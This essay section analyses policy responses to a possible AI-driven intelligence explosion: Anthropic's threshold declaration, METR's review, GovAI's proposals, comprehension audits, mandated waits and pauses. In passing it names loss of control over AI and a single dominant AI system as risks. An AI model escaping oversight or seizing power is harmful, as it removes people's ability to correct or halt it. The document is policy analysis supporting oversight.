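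Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. Zinner compared three versions of its securities filing. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on expected progress.

One day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model, while the declaration concerns where the company's research is heading. But outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the declaration. Anthropic did not explain in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

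The word "expect" let Anthropic make its declaration early, but it also made the decision depend on the company's private judgement.

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. At that point it plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats, attempt unusually ambitious security research, test its models more thoroughly for dangerous behaviour, and publish the results for outside review. The policy recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

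Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped this in February 2026, although an escape clause had already allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. It argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones, and that burdensome thresholds gave it an incentive not to admit that it had reached them.

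Under any commitment of this kind, the more burdensome a response is, the more reason a company has to dispute the evidence that would trigger it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, but to act on an obvious danger even if it falls short of a threshold. Less burdensome responses are easier to honour but prevent less harm. Anthropic's declaration in November placed few immediate burdens on the company, which may be one reason it was willing to make the declaration based on a forecast.

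A company can also reach the right conclusion without adequate evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's February report agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report did not establish this. METR based its own judgment partly on what had happened since the model's release, including the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Such evidence is available only after a model has been in use for some time.

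Anthropic had assumed in its original plan that evidence would arrive in time. When it explained the February changes, it wrote that it had hoped that by the time AI reached the higher thresholds, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help coordinate the response. After two and a half years, it concluded that some parts of the plan had not worked out.

### Measures that need little proof

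Cheap and reversible measures need less proof than expensive ones, and some are useful even without a hard takeoff. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (the September 2026 paper in which Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers OpenAI could run) recommends several such measures. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider an explosion far from certain but warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close".

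The paper's first priority is visibility. Governments would place auditors inside the leading companies and require the companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast the AI is improving, how they spend their research budgets and whether AI takes part in important research decisions. These measures would increase q in the decision formula. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the expected cost of waiting from 8.56 to 6.64, slightly less than the cost of acting at once. Better information would therefore be worth up to 0.36 even to a government that was ready to act without it. This assumes that the government can respond quickly, since early information is of little use if the necessary law takes months to pass.

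The paper also recommends emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological threats, mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. Most of these could happen in a gradual takeoff, so the case for planning does not depend on how likely a singleton is. Another proposal is to give citizens and branches of government ways to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI, which would make it harder for a small group to seize power from within.

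*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a rule that does not require anyone to predict a takeoff. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change in how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to stop developing that research and delay any release that depended on it until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release its work.

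Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while reviewers were making fewer comments per line. A rule requiring a company to understand its AI's research would slow the company most when the AI produced research faster than people could follow, which is also when a hard takeoff would be most likely. The rule would do little to stop a company that understood its work and intended to dominate everyone else.

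### Speed limits, pacing and a pause

GovAI also proposes ways to restrain an explosion, including a limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow and the ability to shut down dangerous experiments. A speed limit affects companies only if progress is fast, so a government could adopt one before knowing which kind of takeoff to expect. But the government would need a reliable way to measure speed. If the legal limit had been twice the old rate, METR's estimate would have been too uncertain to show whether Anthropic was breaking it.

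Companies might also choose the benchmarks on which they improved most slowly. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues, and quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow development at particular points. The law would let the government block risky training and would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

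The effect of such a wait depends on how fast AI is improving. If a new generation takes six months, a 75-day wait cuts the number of generations in ten years from 20 to about 14. If a generation takes only 30 days, the same wait cuts the number in one year from about 12 to three or four. Because the rule would slow a hard takeoff far more than a gradual one, it needs less evidence to justify it than a measure that is equally burdensome in both cases.

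A mandatory wait would also keep generation times from approaching zero, and Ord found that growth can become infinite only if they do. The wait would not limit how much each generation improved, and a company might avoid it by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much stronger" model. Bodkin and colleagues cite a related proposal by Lifland and colleagues that combines a mandatory delay with a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research. The cap would work best if a shortage of experiments is what limits AI researchers.

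A general pause would stop all leading developers from building more capable AI, and Amodei opposes one. It needs the most proof because it stops useful research along with dangerous research. Suppose a mandatory wait does 1 unit of harm and averts 30% of the loss, while a pause does 10 units of harm and averts 40%. If q is 0.3 and L is 100, the wait is worthwhile when the scenario's probability is above about 5%, and the pause when it is above about 32%. These harm figures are invented, and supporters of a pause would dispute them. If a pause does only 3 units of harm, its threshold falls to about 10%. Two people who agree about how likely the scenario is can therefore still disagree about a pause, because they differ on how much harm it would do.

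A single company could also defeat a voluntary pause. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 59%. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not automate its own research.

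GovAI recommends developing the tools to verify an international slowdown before anyone needs them. Paying for inspection technology now would let a government pause later if the evidence gets stronger. Without that technology, it may have no way to check whether its rivals have stopped.

### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists much longer healthy lives and great material abundance among the possible gains. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million deaths that could have been prevented. This is a strong argument against a long pause if the scenario is very unlikely. It is weaker if a short delay would substantially reduce the chance of permanent domination, because most of the benefits would still arrive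 afterwards.

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If companies stopped training stronger models but chip factories kept running, the world would have about 2.5 times as much computing power after a year, at the recent rate of growth. Companies could use it to make up much of the lost time when the pause ended. Preventing this would require limits on chip production too, which would make the pause much more expensive.

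Whether slowing AI development makes a single dominant AI less likely depends on who slows down. If the leader pauses while its rivals continue, they may catch up, which makes a single winner less likely. But if a less careful developer overtakes the leader and keeps accelerating, the pause will only have changed which developer wins.

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want regulation for their own benefit. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Some rules could have this effect whatever the motive. A $20 million audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. If such costs drove smaller companies out, they would make a single dominant developer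 more likely.

Exempting small developers would reduce this problem, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary work. A mandatory wait would apply mainly to companies with the strongest models and would give the others time to catch up. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore more convincing against expensive audits and licences than against a wait.

The power to block training is also risky, because a government that could stop every private project while secretly continuing its own would be well placed to dominate. To prevent this, the government's AI projects would have to follow the same limits and be open to inspectors it could not dismiss.
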